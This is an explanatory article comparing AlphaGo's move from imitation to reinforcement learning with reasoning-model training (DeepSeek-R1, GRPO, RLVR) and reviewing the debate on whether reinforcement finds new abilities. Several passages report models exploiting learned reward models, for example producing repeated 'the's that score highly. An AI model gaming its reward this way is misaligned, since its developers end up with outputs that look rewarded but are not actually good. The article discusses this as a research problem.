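# What AlphaGo's path from imitation to reinforcement learning predicts for language-model reasoning

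## How was AlphaGo trained, and how does reasoning training resemble it?

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional player at the full game without a handicap. Its neural network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then played against earlier versions of itself and shifted towards the moves that won. Reasoning language models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, go through a similar sequence. Their developers train them first on an enormous amount of human text, then on problems whose answers a computer can check.

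AlphaGo and its successors became far stronger than the people whose games AlphaGo had copied. If the resemblance is more than superficial, language models should likewise acquire abilities they did not learn from human text. Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether reinforcement learning has this effect on language models or mostly makes them more reliable at what they could already do. The argument depends on how the two training pipelines work, especially on which parts of AlphaGo made it stronger than the players it copied.

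### AlphaGo, stage by stage

Both players in Go see the whole board, but a typical position allows about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150, so no computer could work through every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how to reduce the search by looking only at promising moves and by judging positions without playing them to the end. Promising moves are chosen using a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next move and is here a neural network. Positions are judged by a value network, which estimates how likely each one is to lead to a win.

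DeepMind began with the policy and with imitation learning, which means training a network to predict what humans did. The data came from KGS, an online Go server: 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. For each position $s$, training changed the network's weights $\sigma$ so as to make the human's actual move $a$ more probable:

$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

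After three weeks of training on 50 graphics processors, the most accurate version picked the human's move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best system from any other group. For matches, DeepMind chose a smaller network that scored 55.4%. The more accurate version used a larger network, with its output averaged over eight rotations and reflections of the board, and was so slow that, inside the full program, it won only 5% of games against the match network.

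The second stage took a copy of the imitation network and trained it by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a reward. The copy played whole games against a randomly chosen earlier version of itself, an arrangement known as self-play. A pool of past versions kept it from learning tricks that beat only its latest self. No move earned anything until the game was over. Then every move by the winner counted +1 and every move by the loser −1:

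$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

This is the imitation update with two changes. The move $a_t$ comes from the network instead of a human, and the result $z_t$ determines whether that move becomes more or less probable. The method, a policy gradient, is crude because it also strengthens the bad moves in a won game, and only averaging over many games separates good moves from bad ones. Training took one day and about 1.28 million games (10,000 batches of 128).

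The reinforced network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations per move and the network did not look ahead. Silver and colleagues compare this with an 11% win rate against Pachi for a network trained only on human games. That was an earlier network that Maddison and colleagues published in 2015, not AlphaGo's own policy before reinforcement. The 80% figure is therefore a better measure of the effect of self-play than the rise from 11% to 85%, which also reflects every other difference between the two networks.

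DeepMind then used the reinforced policy to generate more than 30 million self-play games, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict the winner. It used only one position per game because an earlier attempt to train on complete human games had failed. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result, so the network memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training data and 0.37 on new positions. With the self-play data, the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

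During games, AlphaGo combined these parts through Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a look-ahead search that explores promising continuations and chooses better moves than the policy alone. Each simulation follows a path down a tree of possible positions. At every step it takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers: the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to so far, and a bonus that is proportional to the policy's probability for the move and shrinks with each visit. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averages two evaluations of the position, one from the value network and one from playing the game out with a small, fast policy. It then uses the result to update the averages for the moves along the path. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

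The imitation policy supplied the probabilities that guided this search. The reinforced policy was stronger, but the whole program played worse with it. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans spread their choices over several promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one. Reinforcement learning influenced the finished program only through the value network, which did better when DeepMind derived it from the reinforced policy than from the imitation policy.

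An internal tournament, scored in Elo points, gives a rough idea of how much each part contributed. On this scale, a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. The imitation policy alone rated 1,517, and the full single-machine program rated 2,890. Going by the 80% result, reinforcement learning added somewhat more than 230 points to the policy. Search, together with the value network and fast playouts, added nearly 1,400. This difference matters when arguing from AlphaGo to language models, because reasoning training most resembles the policy-gradient stage, which produced the smaller gain.

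A version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016, in a match now remembered largely for its move 37 in the second game.

### AlphaGo Zero and the removal of human games

In 2017 DeepMind stopped training on human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and random play. DeepMind also removed the hand-designed input features and the fast playouts, and merged the policy and value networks into one. The program still had built-in knowledge of the rules of Go, the shape of the board and its symmetries.

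The larger change was to put the search inside the training loop. In the 2016 program, MCTS improved the moves at play time and the policy learned nothing from it. In AlphaGo Zero every self-play move came from a search of 1,600 simulations, and the network then trained towards the search's output. With $p$ for the network's move probabilities, $v$ for its estimate of the result, $\pi$ for the probabilities the search arrived at and $z$ for the actual winner, training minimised

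$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the last term only keeps the weights small. The middle term is imitation again, with the search in the place of the human expert. Because the search usually picks much stronger moves than the raw network, each round gives the network something better than itself to copy. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. This differs a good deal from the policy gradient of 2016, where the only signal was who had won.

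After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and later preferred previously unknown variants. A second, larger run of 40 days and 29 million games produced a player that beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

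Two comparisons indicate that, in Go, starting from human games was unnecessary. DeepMind trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on KGS games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network ever did and played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Master, which used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm but started from human data, also lost to AlphaGo Zero, though this comparison is less clean because Master also kept the hand-designed features and the playouts. AlphaGo Zero still depended heavily on search. Its final version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, a drop of more than 2,000 points, even though its network had trained for 40 days on the results of search. AlphaGo Zero is therefore evidence for reinforcement learning with search in the loop, but it is little evidence of how far the simpler method of 2016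 would have gone without search.

### How developers train a reasoning model

A language model is also a policy. It takes the text so far as input instead of a board position, and it chooses tokens, which are words or fragments of words, instead of moves. Pretraining produces the base model by adjusting the network to make the token that came next in a human text more probable, which is the same update as in AlphaGo's first stage.

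The best-known public example of reasoning training is old by 2026 standards, but its developers described it in unusual detail, and many later recipes build on theirs. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how they were trained, as does a journal version published that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Both models were trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used plain web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic text, but it acknowledges that some pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model did not learn to imitate only humans. The text also included a lot of mathematics and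 code, which DeepSeek credits with helping the base model produce plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

Many developers then add supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further imitation training on chosen examples, often worked solutions. DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore.

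The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought) and then an answer, which a program called a verifier checks. In *Lecture 5* of his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert gives the toy example of a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20. It earns a reward of 1 if the number extracted from its output equals 77, and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the verifier runs the code against test cases. For mathematics, DeepSeek kept problems with a definite final answer and excluded proofs, because the correctness of a proof is hard to determine automatically. The verifier checks only the answer, so a chain of thought that reaches 77 by a lucky mistake earns the full reward, much as a bad move in a won game did in AlphaGo's self-play.

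Before RLVR, reinforcement learning on language models mostly used a second neural network, trained on human preferences, to score the outputs. DeepSeek avoided such networks for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit their flaws, getting high scores for poor answers. The textbook chapter *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the availability of checkable rewards as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning systems of 2024 to 2026.

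A reward has to become a change in the weights, and DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) for this. For each problem the model produces a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. GRPO scores attempt $i$ against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ plays the role that the result $z_t$ played in AlphaGo. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage rises to nearly 4, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, their scores are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from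 the problem. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by changing an attempt's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

AlphaGo's self-play stage used a similar subtraction. On a second pass through training, DeepMind subtracted the value network's estimate from each result, so that winning from an already winning position counted for little, and reported a small gain. GRPO subtracts the group's average instead, so it needs no value network. DeepSeek left it out because a value model is usually about as large as the policy and would have to predict the final reward from a partial chain of thought, which the policy may later revise or contradict.

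Each R1-Zero training step used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts, more than four times the number of games in AlphaGo's policy-gradient stage. A second reward of equal weight went to outputs that put the reasoning between the prescribed tags. DeepSeek initially allowed up to 32,768 tokens per attempt and doubled the limit after step 8,200, when both accuracy and length jumped. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the average accuracy of a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several attempts reached 86.7%. Outputs grew longer throughout training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start. The run took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors and cost roughly 200,000 US dollars at rental prices, excluding pretraining.

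R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek put imitation back in:

- It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and another model had rewritten in a more natural style.
- It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
- It collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the result, added 200,000 on other subjects, and fine-tuned the base model on the lot.
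- It finished with 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning, and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because the model began to exploit them.

AIME accuracy fell to 59.0% after the first fine-tuning and was 79.8% at the end of training. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the drop to the small number of fine-tuning examples. Adding imitation raised R1's final AIME accuracy very little over R1-Zero's, but it greatly improved how well the model followed instructions.

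Despite its name, R1-Zero's training most resembles that of AlphaGo's reinforced policy of 2016, which learned first by imitation and then by policy gradient on the final result. R1-Zero skipped fine-tuning on worked solutions, but it started from a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of largely human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random weights. Starting from random weights looks hopeless for language models, since a random network would never produce a correct solution to reward. Lambert goes further and reports that, according to several sources, reinforcement learning for reasoning became viable only with base models from about 2024 onwards.

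### RLVR in 2026 and the parts of AlphaGo it lacks

Outsiders learn about current practice mostly from the developers of open models, so this account may not describe the leading closed models well. According to Lambert, the picture of one problem, one answer and one automatic check is now a simplification used for teaching. Developers mix verifiable rewards with written grading criteria (rubrics) and learned preferences, and they have moved from mathematics and code puzzles to agents, models that use tools over many steps. DeepSeek's V3.2 (December 2025) already built its reasoning into tool use, and the open models of spring 2026 are aimed at long coding and engineering tasks, where rewards are harder to obtain. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes training on long tasks as prone to collapse or stall when rewards are sparse and hard to verify, and finds that researchers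 are increasingly working on how to grade an agent's actions reliably.

Some changes address weaknesses in the formula above. The model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, so many developers sample attempts beforehand and keep the problems it solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time. Others discard uninformative groups during training and refill the batch. For its MiMo-V2-Flash model of December 2025, Xiaomi trained a specialist model for each domain, then trained a single student to match the specialists token by token. This is distillation, imitation of a stronger model's outputs, and it gives the student a signal at every token instead of one at the end.

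Filtering problems by difficulty partly reproduces what self-play did automatically for AlphaGo. In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the program and improves with it, so the program can still win or lose however good it gets. In standard RLVR, a language model trains on problems that someone has to find, and those problems don't get harder as the model improves.

Reasoning training does not always lack a value network. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains one, and the open project Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO in February 2025 to repeat R1-Zero's approach. In DeepSeek's own test on a mathematics benchmark, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO. But this kind of value model only steadies the updates, whereas AlphaGo's guided a search. RLVR does not routinely use search, because of how text differs from a Go board. A model can try an approach in its chain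 of thought, drop it and try another, but all of that is still the policy's own output. No separate procedure gives the policy something better to learn from, the way MCTS did in AlphaGo Zero.

| Part | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Reasoning model with RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of humans | 29.4 million positions from human games | None | Pretraining on trillions of tokens of text; often SFT as well |
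| Reinforcement signal for the policy | Policy gradient on the game's result | Training towards the search's move probabilities | Policy gradient on the checked answer, often with GRPO |
| Source of the reward | Rules of Go: +1 or −1 | Rules of Go: +1 or −1 | Verifier: 1 or 0; mixed with other rewards in 2026 |
| Source of new tasks | Self-play | Self-play | A collected set of problems, filtered by difficulty |
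| Opponent | Earlier versions of the policy | The best version so far | **No standard counterpart** |
| Value network | Separate network, used in search | Merged with the policy, used in search | **No standard counterpart**; PPO trains one, but only for the updates |
| Search when playing or answering | MCTS | MCTS | **No standard counterpart**; one chain of thought, sometimes a majority vote |
| Search during training | None for the policy | MCTS at every move | **No standard counterpart** |

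## What does the game precedent predict, and who argues from it?

People who compare language models with AlphaGo draw at least five different predictions from the comparison, and one could be true without the others. For example, a model might outperform the people it learned from and still need their text to begin training.

| Prediction | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
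| 1. Reinforcement lifts performance above the imitated level | The model outperforms the best of the people whose work it learned from | It improves on its starting model, then levels off at the standard of the best human work |
| 2. Reinforcement finds strategies absent from the human data | Correct solutions that neither the human record nor a feasible number of samples from the starting model contains | The starting model produces the same solutions if it gets enough attempts |
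| 3. Gains continue with more reinforcement compute | Accuracy on unseen problems keeps rising as runs get longer | Accuracy flattens even with a supply of fresh problems of the right difficulty |
| 4. The imitation stage eventually becomes unnecessary | A model reinforced from random weights matches one that began with human text | Reinforcement keeps failing, or does much worse, without pretraining |
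| 5. The policy grows stronger but less varied | Single attempts get better while the range of different solutions shrinks | Single attempts get better and the range holds or widens |

The first prediction has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, reinforcement learning makes a model better than the imitator it started from, as happened with R1-Zero on the AIME. On the strong reading, the model becomes better than the people it imitated. AlphaGo as a whole did that, but its reinforced policy alone probably didn't. Silver and colleagues rank Pachi, an open-source program, at 2 dan amateur on KGS and treat 230 Elo points as roughly one dan. The policy beat Pachi 85% of the time without search, which implies a lead of about 300 points and a rank of 3 dan or slightly above. It had learned from the games of 6 to 9 dan players. The conversion is crude, because results against a single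 program translate poorly into ranks, but the gap is wide. AlphaGo's policy-gradient stage therefore gives little support to the strong reading unless something like search is added.

The third prediction draws mostly on AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit AlphaZero with "potentially unlimited scalability" in network size, amount of experience and thinking time. Of these three, a longer RLVR run directly increases only experience. But outputs also tend to get longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, so part of any gain may come from more thinking per answer.

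The fifth prediction is that reinforcement learning should improve a language model's first answer more than the best of its many answers, if language models behave as AlphaGo did. AlphaGo's search worked better with the imitation policy than with the stronger reinforced one, presumably because human choices are more varied, as Silver and colleagues suggest. A search that rarely considers alternatives to the policy's favourite move has little chance to correct it.

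### Karpathy on rewards

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, argued in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024) that language models had not yet been trained in the way that made AlphaGo strong. Developers were then using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is based on human preferences and uses a network called the reward model to score outputs.

Karpathy imagines training AlphaGo with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People would compare pairs of board positions and say which they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, DeepMind would train a reward model to predict their choices, then train the policy to maximize the reward model's score. He expects this would have achieved little, for two reasons. People's impressions of a position can be a misleading guide to the actual goal, which is to win. Worse, the policy would soon find bad positions, unlike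 any in the comparisons, that the reward model happened to score highly. He reports that language models had the same problem and could end up answering many prompts with a string of repeated "the"s, so developers had to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

He still thought RLHF was useful, because people can choose the best of several poems more easily than they can write one. But he argued that open-ended tasks, such as summarising an article, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python, lacked an equivalent of winning the game. He wrote that whoever solved this would have a model with "a real shot of beating humans in open-domain problem solving".

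RLVR solved part of this problem, because a computer can run test cases on Python code, though it still cannot check whether a joke is funny. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published that December, Karpathy described RLVR as a major new stage of training. He considered its rewards objective and impossible to game, although a mistake that happens to pass the check can still earn the full reward. In his account, these rewards let developers train for much longer, partly with compute they would otherwise have spent on pretraining. He also thought that RLVR taught models problem-solving strategies they could hardly have learned by imitation. By then he accepted the first three predictions, at least in part, for problems whose answers a computer can check.

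Karpathy did not extend this to reinforcement learning in general. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning* reports that in 2025 he expected reinforcement fine-tuning to keep growing but thought real breakthroughs would need other ways of learning. He saw the immediate shortage as one of large, varied sets of training environments. Go never had that shortage, because self-play produced the tasks. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he also called the field's earlier concentration on games a misstep that OpenAI had shared while he was there.

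### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, make the fullest case for optimism. They argue that imitation can make a system competent at many things but probably cannot make it superhuman at most of the important ones. High-quality human data is running out, and it can't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has thought of yet. A system that keeps improving therefore needs data that improves along with it. Self-play provided such data, and Silver and Sutton expect agents to get the same benefit by acting in the world and learning from the consequences.

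Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It writes proofs in a formal language that a program can check. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a system can learn mathematics mostly through reinforcement rather than imitation. It is weaker evidence for fields that have no proof checker.

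Silver and Sutton acknowledge that AlphaZero-style agents never made the jump from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. They propose using "grounded rewards", which measure what happened after an action. If an expert judges cake recipes only by reading them, a system trained on those judgments cannot find good recipes that the expert fails to appreciate. By contrast, someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty supplies a grounded reward. Other possible grounded rewards include heart rate, exam results and carbon dioxide levels.

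The difficulty returns when a user wants something that no single measurement captures. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine many signals into one reward, and that user feedback could correct it over time. But that network is also a learned reward model, so Karpathy's second objection applies: a policy trained against it for long enough tends to find its mistakes. Grounding the inputs should help, since an agent can't lower a user's measured heart rate just by writing something that sounds convincing. It is an open question whether occasional user feedback would be enough to correct the remaining errors in time, and *Welcome to the Era of Experience* reports no experiment that tests this.

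The essay also predicts changes in how models reason. Silver and Sutton argue that human language is unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought, and that a model that imitates human reasoning inherits human errors. A system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and only experiments could have corrected it. This argument supports the second prediction fairly strongly in empirical science, but less so in mathematics, where a model can check a result without observing anything.

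On the fourth prediction, Silver and Sutton are more cautious than their admirers. They expect experience to far exceed human data, but they still describe a small amount of human data as helpful to a large amount of autonomous learning. Sutton alone goes further. According to Web Directions' summary of an interview, *Richard Sutton*, he considers language models a dead end because they predict what a person would say, lack real goals, and may be replaced by systems that learn from experience throughout. Silver has committed his career to the idea. *Learning from experience* (2026) reports that he left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, with a seed round of around one billion dollars.

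### Can reinforcement learning do without imitation?

After R1 came out, the AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland argued for the fourth prediction by listing precedents. AlphaGo learned from human experts, and then AlphaZero learned from self-play alone and beat it decisively. Agents that learned from human play did passably at the video game Minecraft, and then DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds on its own. Theorem provers learned from human proofs, and then AlphaProof won silver at the Olympiad. Hoogland's last entry begins with a language model pretrained on all human data and breaks off at "Then...". He sees imitation as scaffolding that developers use to get reinforcement learning working and can later remove. He worried that safety researchers had stopped treating AlphaZero as a guide to what was coming.

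The replies challenged the list item by item. DreamerV3 learned without imitation, but its designers rewarded it for each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond and made blocks easier to break. AlphaProof began from a pretrained language model and trained on problems written by people, so one commenter thought it was closer to AlphaGo than to AlphaZero. Silver and Sutton report that it started with 100,000 human proofs, which supports that comparison. Others pointed out that Go provides unlimited data and a reward that no player can cheat. Board games are therefore the only entry on the list where reinforcement fully replaced imitation without much help from the designers, and they are also the entry least like ordinary language.

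In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) tried to test the idea directly. They suspect that predicting the next token teaches a model shallow correlations, which then trap it in a "local minimum", a state that no small change can improve. AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo in several ways, so they ran a controlled comparison on a small 9×9 Go board. One network started from random weights and learned by reinforcement alone. Others first learned to imitate games by the top 100 players, and some of these then trained by reinforcement with a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, as GRPO's penalty on drift does.

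| Opponent of the network trained by reinforcement alone | Its win rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with a weak penalty (0.1) | 66% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with a strong penalty (0.5) | 92% |

The win rates show that tying a policy to its human starting point holds it back, and that a tighter tie holds it back more, but not that imitation itself is harmful. Han and colleagues concede that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of network could arrive at the same best policy. They add that developers can't just drop the penalty for language models, because the models would start producing gibberish that still earns reward. But that is mainly a failure of learned reward models. A verifier that compares a final number with the right answer is much less likely to reward gibberish, so dropping the penalty may be less of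 a problem in RLVR than they suppose.

Their language-model experiment is less relevant to the question. They trained a pretrained Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about which vectors are perpendicular. With reinforcement learning alone, its accuracy on unseen questions rose from 89% to 93%. When SFT on bare questions and answers came first, the model reached 100% on the training questions but only 80% on unseen ones. The SFT had taught it to answer immediately, so it wrote out no reasoning for reinforcement learning to improve. This is a reason to avoid fine-tuning on answers without working, but it doesn't show whether pretraining is dispensable, since both versions were pretrained.

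Another of their results arguably favours the order of training they criticise. They gave six models simple tasks in an obscure programming language with only eight commands. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model trained by pretraining and then reinforcement, copied a short string correctly in 95% of cases, while none of the other five exceeded 9%. o1 failed to sort five items in 99% of cases, and the models differ in more than their reinforcement, but imitation had evidently not limited o1 to the level of the others.

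Han and colleagues propose training language models first on artificial tasks that use few symbols, then transferring the resulting reasoning skill to language. They avoid starting from random text because a random network with a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens would almost never produce a correct chain of thought. They acknowledge that such training could be very expensive, and that badly chosen tasks could limit a model just as human text does.

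Jason Wei, who works on reinforcement learning for language models, takes a more modest position that fits current practice better. He writes in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that imitation is useful for getting a model's pass rate above zero. After that, developers generally prefer to train on the model's own attempts, because its strengths differ from a human's. The pass rate must be above zero because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems it never solves. On this account, imitation has a limited role, but language models don't yet have another way to reach that starting point.

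Karpathy doubts that the game result carries over. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) reports that he regards AlphaZero as weak evidence because Go is a closed game with fixed rules. He also rejects the argument that animals learn from experience alone. A zebra runs within minutes of birth, which it could not have learned by twitching its muscles at random, so evolution must have done a kind of pretraining. He leaves open whether anyone could build a system that learns purely by interacting with the world, and thinks the question deserves serious money and time.

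### What was new about move 37?

Move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol has become the standard example of a machine going beyond its human teachers, and therefore of the second prediction. Google DeepMind puts the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, based on AlphaGo's own estimate. A speaker quoted by Google Arts & Culture says no experienced player would ever have chosen it.

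If each of the 29.4 million positions in AlphaGo's human data had offered one move with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the players would have made about 2,900 such moves. Google DeepMind gives the same odds for a human move, Lee Sedol's move 78, which helped him win the fourth game.

Rare moves are also easy to find. A strong player would hardly ever make most of the 250 or so legal moves in a position, and nearly all of those moves are bad. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, explains in the Google Arts & Culture exhibit that a random move can be original but counts as creative only if it also works. AlphaGo's achievement was to recognise that move 37 was good. Its imitation policy had ranked the move very low, and it chose the move because of the evaluations its search gathered. A standard reasoning model has no separate search to override its initial ranking of options, so move 37 is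 weaker evidence for RLVR than its fame suggests.

Now suppose that someone samples moves from the imitation policy in that position and has a reliable way to recognise a good one. If a move has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 10^{-4}$, this comes to about 63% for $k = 10{,}000$ samples and 95% for 30,000. By this standard, the imitation policy could already produce move 37, and a training method that made the move more likely would only have been sharpening, or raising the probability of correct solutions that the starting model could already produce.

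The conclusion changes if success takes ten such moves in a row. If each has a probability of 1 in 10,000 given the ones before it, the whole sequence has probability $(10^{-4})^{10} = 10^{-40}$, and the chance of seeing it in a trillion attempts is about $10^{-28}$. A policy that plays the sequence reliably has made a discovery, in the sense that the starting model would not have produced this correct solution in any feasible number of attempts, even though it could have produced each individual move.

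The individual steps can even be familiar. In the forum discussion *What was so great about Move 37*, one commenter considers a game in which Lee Sedol used a "broken ladder", a pattern that players associate with beginners. The commenter suggests that professionals would normally miss such a plan because it starts with a few moves that look obviously bad, and they stop reading after the first. The unusual part was following the moves far enough to see the profit.

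Counting whole sequences has a trap of its own, which is that almost every long sequence is improbable. If each move in an ordinary 150-move game had a probability of one half, that exact game would have a probability of about $10^{-45}$, lower than that of the ten brilliant moves. Nobody would call it a discovery, because countless other games would have done as well. A fair count adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that succeed:

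$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{y \in C} \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $C$ is the set of correct solutions, and $y_t$ is step $t$ of solution $y$. A problem with many routes to the answer can be easy for the starting model even though each route is very unlikely. The ten-move example counts as a discovery only if there is no easier way to win.

Whether training rewards partial progress also matters. If each of the ten moves improves the result a little by itself, the policy needs about 10,000 attempts to find the first one, which reinforcement then makes common. Finding the second takes another 10,000, and the whole sequence takes around 100,000 attempts instead of $10^{40}$. Go can work like this, since one good move raises the chance of winning even if the next is ordinary. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives no reward for nine correct steps out of ten, so the policy might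 never find the same sequence. When training does reward partial progress, each round is sharpening relative to the round before, but the ten rounds together amount to a discovery relative to the starting model.

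## Do reinforced models solve problems their starting models cannot?

Average accuracy cannot distinguish discovery from sharpening. If a model's benchmark score rises from 10% to 60%, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable on problems it used to solve one time in ten. Researchers therefore also measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of $k$ sampled attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy. At large $k$, pass@k approximates the size of a model's coverage, the set of problems it can solve within a large but feasible number of attempts.

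Pass@1 and pass@k can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@256 is $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or about 99%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves 60 of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 is now 54%, 27 times the base model's, but its pass@256 is only 60%, and more attempts would not raise it. The base model overtakes it near $k = 45$, where $1 - 0.98^k$ reaches 60%.

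Making exactly $k$ attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead make a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and average the following over all problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts chosen at random from the $n$ are all wrong. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average. If 1 of 128 attempts is correct, the problem contributes 0.5 to pass@64. At $k = n$, the formula gives 1 to any problem with a correct attempt and 0 to the rest. The estimate is noisiest there because one lucky attempt can change a problem's score from 0 to 1.

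### Base models overtake at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues began the current dispute in April 2025 by comparing reinforced models with their starting models at large $k$ (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). Other groups had trained most of the reinforced models with GRPO.

| Subject | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
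| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

In mathematics, reinforcement learning started directly from the base model, as it did for R1-Zero. For programming and images, where that approach is unstable, it started from models that had already been fine-tuned. The starting model and its reinforced version got the same prompt, without worked examples. Both were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, a moderate level of randomness, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. Each attempt could run to 16,384 tokens. Yue and colleagues sampled 128 attempts per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

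The reinforced models scored higher with one attempt per problem ($k = 1$), but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two reinforced models known for strong AIME results, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but fell behind as $k$ increased. Programming and image problems showed the same pattern.

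The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its reinforced version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On the part of LiveCodeBench for which Yue and colleagues list the solved problems, the starting model solved 23 and the reinforced one solved 20. Both models solved 19 of the same problems, so reinforcement gained one problem and lost four. The gained problem may be a discovery, but chance could also explain it.

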